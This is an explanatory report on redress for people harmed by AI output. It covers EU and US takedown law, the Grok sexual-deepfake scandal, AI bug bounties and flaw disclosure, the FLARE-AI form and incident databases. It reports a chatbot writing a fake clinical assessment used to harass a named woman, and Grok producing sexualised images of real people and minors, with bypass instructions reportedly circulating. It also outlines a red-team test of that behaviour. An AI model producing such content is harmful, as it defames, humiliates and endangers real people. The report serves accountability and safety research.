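National or EU law determines what is illegal, so a cruel post may be lawful. A hosting company is normally not liable for content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it leaves content up after receiving a notice that makes the illegality obvious without detailed legal analysis. A faked nude of a named woman might meet this test easily, but an accusation that she stole from a client probably wouldn't, because a moderator can't tell whether it is true.

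The company must confirm receipt of the report, decide without undue delay, and tell the sender its decision and how to challenge it. The law sets no deadline in hours. If the company removes the post, it must give the person who posted it a statement of reasons, but it doesn't have to give the victim a comparable explanation if it leaves the post up.

A victim who disagrees with the platform's decision can complain to the platform within six months of it, and the platform can't leave the complaint to software alone. She can then go to an independent dispute body, usually free or for a small fee, but the platform doesn't have to follow its ruling. Both rights apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, but most small companies are exempt.

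Platforms must also prioritise notices from *trusted flaggers*, which are organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, independence and accuracy. Individuals cannot hold this status, but a victim can ask a trusted flagger to report the content for her. The hate-speech monitoring described earlier suggests that this could help a lot.

Platforms often don't meet their duty to tell people what happened to their reports. Auditors gave more negative opinions on this duty than on any other in the audits that KPMG compared.

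### How much of this applies to ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI assistant in the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has since reported about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function. The extra duties apply from January 2027, and OpenAI can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching them.

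The Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function. It treats ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", a generative system that also works as a search engine because it can look things up on the web, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations never involve a search. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its private messages. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled the question.

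It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. A year before the designation, the law professor Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT didn't seem to fit any of the law's three main categories of service. ChatGPT arguably acts as a host when it stores users' conversations and customised chatbots, but its answers come from OpenAI's own model, and the law was written for material that users supply.

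OpenAI acts as if at least some of the reporting rules apply to it. Its DSA report for 2025 covers the chat interface, search, customised chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of Sora, and OpenAI mentions notices from trusted flaggers, internal complaints and outside dispute settlement. The table shows how far each set of duties probably extends.

| Duties | Services they bind | Position of ChatGPT |
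|---|---|---|
| Accept notices, decide, tell the sender | Hosting services | OpenAI has a form, but the status of private chats is unsettled |
| Internal complaints, dispute bodies, priority for trusted flaggers | Online platforms that spread content to the public | Strongest case for public chatbots and forums, weak for private chats |
| Risk assessments, annual audits, data for researchers | Very large platforms and search engines | Search from January 2027, chat function unclear |

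The new duties that begin in January concern how OpenAI manages risks across its whole service. They don't give bystanders a new right to a reply. They could lead to better reporting forms, but only if OpenAI or its auditors treat harm to non-users as one of those risks.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act covers far less material than the DSA but sets a firm deadline. A covered platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate photo or video, real or AI-generated, shared without the consent of the person in it. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

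The person in the image, or someone they authorise, can file a removal request. According to JD Supra's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*, the request needs a signature, identification of the person shown, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that it was shared without consent, and contact details. The FTC tells platforms to think about how people without accounts can file easily. It also says platforms should give each request a number and tell the person who filed it whether the image was removed and, if not, why.

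The law counts an image as intimate only if it shows nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini generally doesn't qualify, however humiliating it is. This requirement excludes many of the pictures people asked Grok to make.

A covered platform is a public website or app that mainly provides a forum for users' content, or one that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. The Act excludes email. Social networks clearly qualify, but a general chatbot might not, because its conversations are private. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, say it is unclear how broadly the FTC will read "service". They suggest that companies should consider complying even if providing such a forum is not their main business.

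The FTC began enforcing the rules on 19 May 2026. Its chairman had already written to more than a dozen large companies, including X, Meta and Microsoft (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law*, 2026). On 20 May the agency sent warnings to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools. In the template letter, FTC staff say they have reason to believe the company is a covered platform, and that it seems to offer no removal process. This suggests that the FTC thinks an image-generating tool can fall under the law, although the letter is not a formal finding.

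If a platform ignores a removal request for 48 hours, the victim can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC can't take down the picture, but it can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, so 100 ignored requests could cost a platform about $5.3 million if each counted as one violation. FTC staff say they are monitoring compliance and investigating violations, but a penalty months later would come too late for a victim whose picture was still spreading.

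#### The objection about false takedowns

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that people will use the law to remove lawful material. Platforms can be penalized for leaving up an unlawful image but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so a cautious company with 48 hours to decide will often delete an image before checking whether it is lawful. Someone could target a performer's consensual work or a news photograph by claiming that the person in it never agreed. Donald Trump added to the concern when he told Congress, before signing the Act, that he would use it for himself.

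The objection is strongest where the law gives the person who posted the image no way to reply. US copyright law lets an uploader send a counter-notice asking to restore the material, and it penalises people who knowingly make false claims. The removal rules in the Take It Down Act contain neither protection. The DSA requires platforms to explain removals to the person who posted the content, hear complaints, and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless notices.

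Delay also does serious harm, since a fake nude can reach a victim's whole school within hours. Removing a lawful picture for a few days usually does less harm, unless the picture is news about an election. Congress could keep the 48-hour limit and add an appeal after removal, which would protect lawful material without making victims wait longer.

A bill that would create a way to report AI-generated deepfakes for removal cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, despite some senators' First Amendment concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

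### Recognising an image without sharing it

Removing a post doesn't stop someone from uploading the picture again, but *hash matching* can help. A program converts the image into a short string of data, called a hash, which identifies it like a fingerprint. Companies can then compare the hashes of new uploads with a shared list, without anyone having to send them the picture.

Adults can use StopNCII.org, which creates the fingerprint on the victim's device. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child abuse reports, runs a similar service called Take It Down for images of people under 18. The FTC encourages platforms to share fingerprints with both.

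The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so these services need one that tolerates small edits. Meta's PDQ, for example, represents a picture as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them on average, and services commonly treat a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. The invented figures below show what this method can and can't catch.

| Uploaded picture | Positions that differ from the reported image | Match? |
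|---|---|---|
| The same fake, slightly compressed | 6 | Yes |
| The same fake, heavily cropped | 58 | No |
| A new fake made from the same holiday photo | 104 | No |

The last row describes the main problem with generative AI. A harasser can make a new picture in seconds, and its fingerprint won't be on any list. The victim also needs a copy of a fake before she can create a fingerprint, so she can't use the system to prevent the first upload. To catch new images, companies need classifiers that recognise nudity or abuse, but a classifier can't determine whether the woman in a picture consented.

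### Grok, from the first requests to the investigations

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photos, often ordinary ones posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. The people pictured included politicians, celebrities and reportedly children. The earlier estimate of millions of sexualised images includes about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes these as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too definite because the figure is a campaign group's estimate and not every sexualised image meets the legal definition.

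Musk at first seemed to enjoy the trend. When Grok put his face on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, he replied "perfect", according to Techdirt. In early January, X's safety account put the blame on users, warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images of famous women and minors on 7 January. The restrictions on image editing described earlier followed on 9 and 14 January.

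Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January. According to her lawsuit, she reported fake sexual images of herself to X, which replied that they did not break its rules. She says the company later promised to stop Grok from altering her pictures, but more appeared, and X then took away her paid subscription and verification badge. If these allegations are true, X failed to act on a complaint even from someone far better known than most victims.

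Police arrested several men accused of using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases after X had reported them to NCMEC, and xAI sued one of its users in July. These steps may deter others, but a victim can't infer from them whether anyone will act on her report.

The January fixes didn't clear the material from xAI's own site. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and instructions for getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. By then, SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. The discovery doesn't show how many of the images were made after the fixes.

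#### What regulators have done

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X the same month. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October.

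The European Commission opened its own inquiry in January, and Vergnolle still treated it as unresolved on 3 December. She found that X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA in July, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported, but the plan seems to concern an earlier case.

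Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the scandal to raise X's value. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, xAI could hardly have reviewed complaints properly, whatever it promised on its forms.

Lawmakers are now banning the tools themselves. An EU ban on AI nudification systems took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they already have, and the lack of a decision on Grok after nearly a year supports her view. Minnesota has also passed a ban, which xAI is challenging in court. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun such apps but expects xAI to have a good case because the law covers too much lawful speech.

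### Testing whether takedown requests work

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers at the University of Michigan generated 50 nude pictures of invented people and posted them on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as non-consensual nudity.

| Reason given | Images reported | Images removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
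| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | None removed in over three weeks |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If X removed even 14% of the images reported for nudity, a sample of 25 would contain no removals only about 2% of the time. The likely cause is legal pressure. Under US copyright law, a platform risks liability if it ignores a valid notice, while X faced no similar federal deadline for intimate images at the time.

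The pictures showed people who don't exist, and X might have responded differently to a real victim who could confirm her identity. Copyright also won't help every victim, because the photographer usually owns the rights to a photo. A woman may have a claim if the fake was made from her own selfie, but not if it was made from a school portrait.

The Take It Down Act was meant to create the missing pressure. The experiment could be repeated now that the FTC is enforcing the Act, but no one appears to have published such a test. Other evidence from 2026 concerns suspected hate and terrorist material. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' reports of such content. Its responses have become faster, but Ofcom remains concerned about how X deals with the material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

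The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta gave people no adequate way to report scam advertisements they spotted on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of those advertisements used AI-generated versions of public figures to promote investments. Meta can still contest the finding.

### Text that arrives by email

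These rules do little for the woman whose former partner emailed the fake psychological report to her employer. The Take It Down Act covers only images and videos, and it would exclude his email even if he had attached a fake nude. Hash matching could identify further copies of a picture on participating platforms, but it wouldn't catch a letter he can reword each time.

She might argue under the DSA that ChatGPT hosts the conversation in which he wrote the report, and that his email address and a few distinctive sentences are enough to locate it. The law allows extra details when a web address isn't enough. But OpenAI could reply that it can't identify the chat, or that the text is not clearly illegal. Even if she won, OpenAI would only delete the conversation, which she has never seen.

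She needs someone to stop him from producing more. The DSA requires online platforms to warn and then suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, but that duty was designed for public posts, and he has posted nothing. If he put the same PDF on LinkedIn, she could report it, receive a decision and challenge a refusal to remove it. While he only uses email, it may be most useful for her to ask her employer to delete the file and tell her if he sends another.

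## Does vulnerability disclosure cover harm to bystanders?

Security researchers who report flaws to companies usually get a better reception than bystanders do. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge a researcher's report within three business days, but makes no such promise on its abuse forms. Researchers benefit from *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which someone reports a weakness privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes the details. AI companies have adopted this practice, but few accept reports about harmful content through it, and that is what bystanders usually report.

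### How disclosure works for ordinary software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. Suppose a student notices that changing one digit in a clinic's web address shows her another patient's appointments. Her report would go through the six phases in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*:

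1. **Discovery.** The student is the finder. She notes exactly what she did.
2. **Reporting.** She writes privately to the vendor, the company that makes the booking software. If she can't reach it, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** An analyst repeats her steps, confirms the fault and ranks it against other reports.
4. **Remediation.** The vendor develops and tests a repair, ideally a software patch.
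5. **Public awareness.** The vendor or the student publishes the fault and the repair, and the vendor usually credits her.
6. **Deployment.** Every clinic that uses the software installs the patch.

Shared identifiers make this easier. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has catalogued publicly known weaknesses under individual numbers, so the student, the vendor and the clinics can be sure they mean the same fault. Standard product names, types of weakness and severity scores followed in the mid-2000s, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024).

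Researchers often put pressure on the vendor by publishing after 90 days, whether or not the vendor has finished the repair. A team that found a way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data told OpenAI privately and published after the 90 days. Researchers also need legal protection, because testing someone else's system can look like hacking. Many companies therefore offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue people who research in good faith and follow the rules.

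Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. But the CVE system defines a vulnerability as a weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. When ChatGPT writes a humiliating report about a woman, the harm to her falls outside that definition, because nobody has stolen ChatGPT's data, tampered with it or knocked it offline.

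### What AI companies accept and pay for

Many companies add a *bug bounty*, a cash reward for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying and 8% just gave a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI, and the table shows how often their policies included or excluded some of these problems.

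| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies. Only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about such problems. The 41% is rough because the incidents come mostly from news coverage, but the mismatch is large.

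The biggest developers still set much the same limits. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, but leaves harmful content to the report buttons inside its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's rules define the victim as a user whose account someone attacks, not a person a user writes about. Microsoft requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version of the product, and asks for the conversation ID, which a bystander won't have.

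OpenAI's rules come closest to covering bystanders. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of several kinds of problem, including ways to evade suspensions and bans. A researcher who found a reliable way for banned users to return could report it, and the fix would help people whose stalkers had lost their accounts. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks but may consider other flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" if there is a specific way to correct them. A bystander isn't a user, although OpenAI might not apply the phrase that strictly. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward is $7,500, for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

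#### The case for leaving content out

OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for bug bounties because staff can't fix them directly, one at a time. Google has said that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features. An early 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harm that people could already do with other tools. That would probably have ruled out harassment, since people can write abusive messages without a chatbot.

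Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive letters. The comparison is weaker when a chatbot invents a clinical-looking score, because the chatbot then words the accusation and makes it sound expert.

Developers do pay for reports of harmful content when the possible harm worries them enough. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its safeguards on biology, and Anthropic has run an invitation-only bounty for attacks on its safety filters, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Harassment is harder to judge. OpenAI sets its biology challenge in advance, so staff can tell whether an attack has worked. A paragraph about a former girlfriend, however, may be harmless or cruel depending on what the user does with it. But a developer could set an equally clear test for something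 narrower, such as whether the model will score a named private person's character.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose extending disclosure to all *flaws*, which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer would publish a document stating the model's purpose and known limits. Someone reporting a flaw would submit one or more inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how those outputs contradict the document.

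The developer would check the report first. If it rejected the report, the person could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential company data and overrule the developer. Software would repeat the tests on later versions of the model, because a problem can return after an update.

Such a panel could help people with little influence. Cattell and colleagues point out that The New York Times had money and a large audience when it accused OpenAI of copying its articles, advantages that smaller affected parties often lack. Under most current policies, only the company decides whether a report is valid.

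However, Cattell and colleagues warn that AI models are expected to make mistakes, so telling a company that its spam filter missed one email is of little use, whereas a method for getting past the filter every time is valuable. A bystander usually has evidence of only one failure. Cattell and colleagues accept that some failures are unacceptable even once, but the developer's own document largely determines which ones. If a company said that its model had no protections against writing abuse, reports about abuse would be out of scope.

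*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and others, 2025) also argues that outsiders should disclose flaws. Longpre and colleagues draw on that paper in deciding that FLARE-AI, their common reporting form, should accept every kind of flaw. Their definition of a flaw suits bystanders better than Cattell's because it covers behaviour that allows a breach of any written or unwritten safety policy. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit scoring people on their personal traits, so a ChatGPT model that does this on request arguably has a flaw by that definition, whatever OpenAI says the model is for.

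Longpre and colleagues give two main reasons for involving outsiders. Developers can't foresee every setting in which people will use a model, and one flaw may affect several companies' models at once. The first reason applies well to bystanders, since they see what happens to a document after a chatbot produces it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends addressing the second with coordination centres that label each report and pass it on. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report labelled "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

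### The FLARE-AI survey and form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Three of the systems allow anonymous reports, nine have a way to make reports public and eight coordinate with other organisations. The researchers found five problems and designed FLARE-AI to address them.

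| Problem | Finding | What FLARE-AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right channel | Many AI researchers didn't know which forms existed or applied to them | A list of 15 reporting systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Unclear scope | Some forms take only vulnerabilities or only incidents, and they classify harm differently | One form for all flaws and incidents |
| Too many or too few questions | Forms range from 7 to 53 fields, and most miss details that developers need | Six required fields and up to 30 in total |
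| Isolated reports | Little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One report that can go to many recipients |
| Illegal material | Only the AI Incident Database's form has guidance on child sexual abuse material | An early question that stops such reports and gives other contacts |

OpenAI's general form for reporting content, the one a bystander would most likely use, is among the 12. It doesn't allow anonymity, and the researchers found no process for sharing its reports or making them public. OpenAI's form for security researchers allows anonymity and has such a process. The survey is slightly out of date, because the Anthropic form it covers belonged to a programme that Anthropic (2026) has since closed and merged into its bug bounty.

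The FLARE-AI form has eight steps. It opens with yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. The answers determine which questions appear later. The person reporting then gives contact details, if they want to, and names the AI system or selects "unknown".

She chooses the type of harm before describing it, and "harassment/abuse/intimidation" is one of the options under psychological harm. She rates its severity for individuals and for society separately, because a problem that seems minor to one person can be serious across millions. She can also attach evidence and explain how to reproduce the behaviour. She then downloads the report or sends it to suggested recipients, such as the developer, CERT/CC or an incident database. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default.

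The single submission could help the woman with the PDF, who doesn't know which chatbot her former partner used. If she selects "unknown", the software can't suggest a developer, but she can choose several herself instead of filling in a separate form for each. That would also send an accusation against a named man to companies that have never had him as a customer. If she includes his name or hers, she should leave public databases off the list.

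Several organisations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Rewriting a stalking report as a flaw

A flaw report describes something a model will do again for anyone who gives it a similar prompt, rather than one user's conduct. Doe's notice to OpenAI described both the model's behavior and the user's conduct, which need to be handled differently.

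| What Doe told OpenAI | What happens to it in a flaw report |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT scored her 31.2 out of 120 on her former boyfriend's word | Becomes the main finding, which others can test with invented people |
| The documents looked authoritative | Becomes part of the test |
| He could produce far more than he could have written himself | Researchers can test whether ChatGPT ever slows or stops repeated requests about one person |
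| He had been humiliating her for seven months | Becomes background |
| She was having anxiety attacks | Becomes a severity rating |
| His name and email address | No use to someone reproducing the behaviour |
| She wanted OpenAI to ban him | Has no place |

A researcher could turn the first row into a proper report by inventing, say, 20 couples, giving ChatGPT one partner's complaints about the other, and asking for a "psychological assessment" with a score. She would record every prompt and answer, the model version and the date. She would repeat each request, because chatbots vary their answers. If ChatGPT wrote the assessment 30% of the time, one attempt would miss the problem 70% of the time, but ten attempts would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

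OpenAI accepts a report of an attack that hijacks an AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. If it applied the same standard to reports of harassment, a request that worked 30% of the time would not qualify, even though a stalker who kept asking would get his document after three or four attempts on average. For harassment, it makes more sense to measure whether a persistent user eventually succeeds.

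The researcher would also need to suggest a fix. The obvious one is for the model to refuse to judge a named person based on one side of the story, but that could hurt other victims. For example, a woman whose partner controls her money and reads her messages may ask a chatbot whether his behaviour is abusive, and a refusal would fail her. A narrower fix might stop ChatGPT from giving numerical scores or imitating a clinical report, while still letting it discuss the relationship.

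Doe couldn't easily have done this work herself, because she would have had to type her former boyfriend's accusations into ChatGPT and read what came back. By the time she sued, OpenAI had retired the model he allegedly used. Her family still had the documents in their inboxes, but under a rule like Microsoft's, which requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version, a researcher might have had nothing to report.

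The usual 90-day timetable would have been far too slow for her. Counted from her notice, it would have ended on 11 February 2026, after the explicit threats and the man's arrest. A company can reasonably take three months to fix a model while a researcher waits, but someone needs to read an abuse notice within hours or days.

Doe would also lack the pressure that publication puts on a company. Publishing builds a researcher's reputation, but Doe sued under a pseudonym to protect herself.

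So she would need to send OpenAI an abuse notice about the man and let someone else report the flaw. Vulnerability disclosure already allows this, since CERT/CC treats the finder and the reporter as separate roles. A researcher or victims' organisation could collect similar documents from several women, remove the names and test the behaviour the documents have in common.

### Who helped to design the form?

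The 49 people consulted on FLARE-AI included 14 academic researchers, nine employees of AI developers and six people from incident databases and risk repositories. The rest came mostly from security, standards and policy organisations. None of the organisations listed represents victims of stalking, domestic abuse or fake sexual images of adults. The closest is Thorn, a child safety group, which sent one person. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues don't describe a similar test with people harmed by AI.

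After child safety experts pointed out that people might classify child abuse material under human rights or harm to children instead of sexualisation, the designers of the FLARE-AI form made the warning appear for all three categories. People who support stalking victims might have found similar problems. For example, FLARE-AI scans reports for personal information. If the scan removes names and email addresses, an abuse team will lose the details it needs to find the harasser's account.

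Longpre and colleagues compared the 12 existing forms on more than two dozen kinds of information, including the model, the industry, the steps to reproduce a flaw and the attacker's methods. They didn't check whether any form has a field for identifying the offending user or for reporting that someone is in danger now. A bystander using FLARE-AI could put both details in the description, along with a safe way to contact her.

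## What do incident databases do for the person harmed?

A bystander who fills in the FLARE-AI form can send it to an incident database as well as to a developer. The three best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They mainly help researchers and policymakers. A victim may get a public record of what happened, but usually only after a journalist covers her case or she goes to court.

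### How the three databases work

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database and modelled it on aviation, where investigators learn from past accidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to publish. Their current rules are in the second version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) released on 1 October.

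Editors look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and harm (or a near miss) that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. To judge the system's role, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They also need a public source, preferably a court filing, an official notice or a well-sourced article. An editor then writes a title and a summary of about 500 characters, and lists the alleged developer, deployer, victims and systems. The editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true, so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

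AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its scope is broader than the AI Incident Database's and includes disputes such as OpenAI's use of YouTube videos for training. People who fill in AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, must give their real name and email address and link to trusted coverage of the event. AIAAIC promises to keep reports confidential.

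The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and the OECD uses language models to decide which events count as incidents or hazards and to write the summaries and labels. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the organisation doesn't independently verify the information. When that page was archived in September 2025, the OECD was still developing a way for the public to submit reports.

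| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit? | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Anyone who gives a real name | Nobody, as of September 2025 |
| Who decides? | Human editors | AIAAIC's reviewers | Language models |
| What evidence is needed? | A public source | Links to trusted coverage | News articles |
| What is published? | Summary, people and companies involved, text of the sources | Description and classifications | AI-written summary and labels, related articles |
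| Is the developer told? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can the developer reply? | Yes | It can contact AIAAIC with a complaint | Not stated |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |

The AIAAIC figures come from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The other sizes come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). In *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, the AI Incident Database's staff invite any company listed in a record to reply, but they don't mention telling companies that they have been listed.

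### Could the woman with the PDF get her case recorded?

The woman whose former partner emailed the fake psychological report would find the AI Incident Database easier to use than the companies' forms in one respect. She doesn't need to know which chatbot he used, because the editors accept incidents where the exact model is unknown. His covering note, in which he says "the AI" wrote the report, might be enough. The database also counts damage to her reputation as harm, even if the damage is short-lived.

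An editor might object that he could have written a spiteful letter himself. She could reply that her employer took the document seriously because it looked like a clinical assessment, which he probably couldn't have produced alone.

Finding a public source would be harder, since the PDF exists only in a few inboxes. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to use a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and the editors can preserve or corroborate it. She could describe the case on LinkedIn and submit the link, but that would tell her professional network about the accusations, and her former partner would probably see it. Her other options are to interest a journalist or go to court. AIAAIC would also want links to coverage, so she would face the same problem there.

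### Doe's case, 148 days later

Doe sent OpenAI her notice on 13 November 2025. Her lawyers filed her lawsuit on 9 April 2026, and Bloomberg Government reported it the next day. The OECD monitor's entry on her case is also dated 10 April, 148 days after her notice.

The monitor picked up the story almost as soon as it was published. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, when only Doe, the people around her and OpenAI knew about her report. During those months the man threatened her, police arrested him and a court ordered his release. A quicker database would have made no difference, because it would still have depended on a news story. If Doe hadn't sued, there might never have been an entry.

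The entry's date can also mislead researchers. Someone counting the monitor's entries by month would place Doe's case in April 2026, about a year after the harassment began. The AI Incident Database partly avoids this problem because its editors use the date of the harm when they can establish it, and the date of a lawsuit only when they can't.

A stalking case in Pittsburgh followed a similar path. The OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2 December 2025) reports that a man was indicted for stalking more than ten women. The AI Incident Database's record of the case is based on an article about the indictment and a Justice Department announcement that the man had pleaded guilty. By the time either database covered the case, federal prosecutors were already acting for the women.

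Relying on news also produces duplicates. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage often becomes a new entry. It has at least three entries for the Florida State University shooting of April 2025: *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* and *Florida Investigates OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in FSU Shooting and Other Harms*, both from early April 2026, and *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter*, from May. The AI Incident Database put 46 reports about the shooting into one record.

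Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in 2025 where a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

### Why most harms never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The table applies them to 10,000 cases in which someone uses a chatbot to harass a private person. The cases and the pass rates are invented.

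| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was involved | 30% | 1,800 |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 70% | 1,260 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 10% | 126 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 20% | About 25 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | 80% | About 20 |

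Only 0.2% of the cases get into the database, although no single filter removes more than 90% of the cases that reach it. Even if half of the recorded cases were reported instead of a tenth, with the other filters unchanged, the database would gain about 80 entries and still miss 99% of the harm.

The filters are also biased. Mengesha and colleagues list visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, media interest, geography and language, and *victim voice* (roughly, how able and willing the victim is to speak out). An English-speaking victim with money and a dramatic story has a good chance of appearing in a database. Stalking victims often have good reasons to keep quiet, and publicity may be what the stalker wants.

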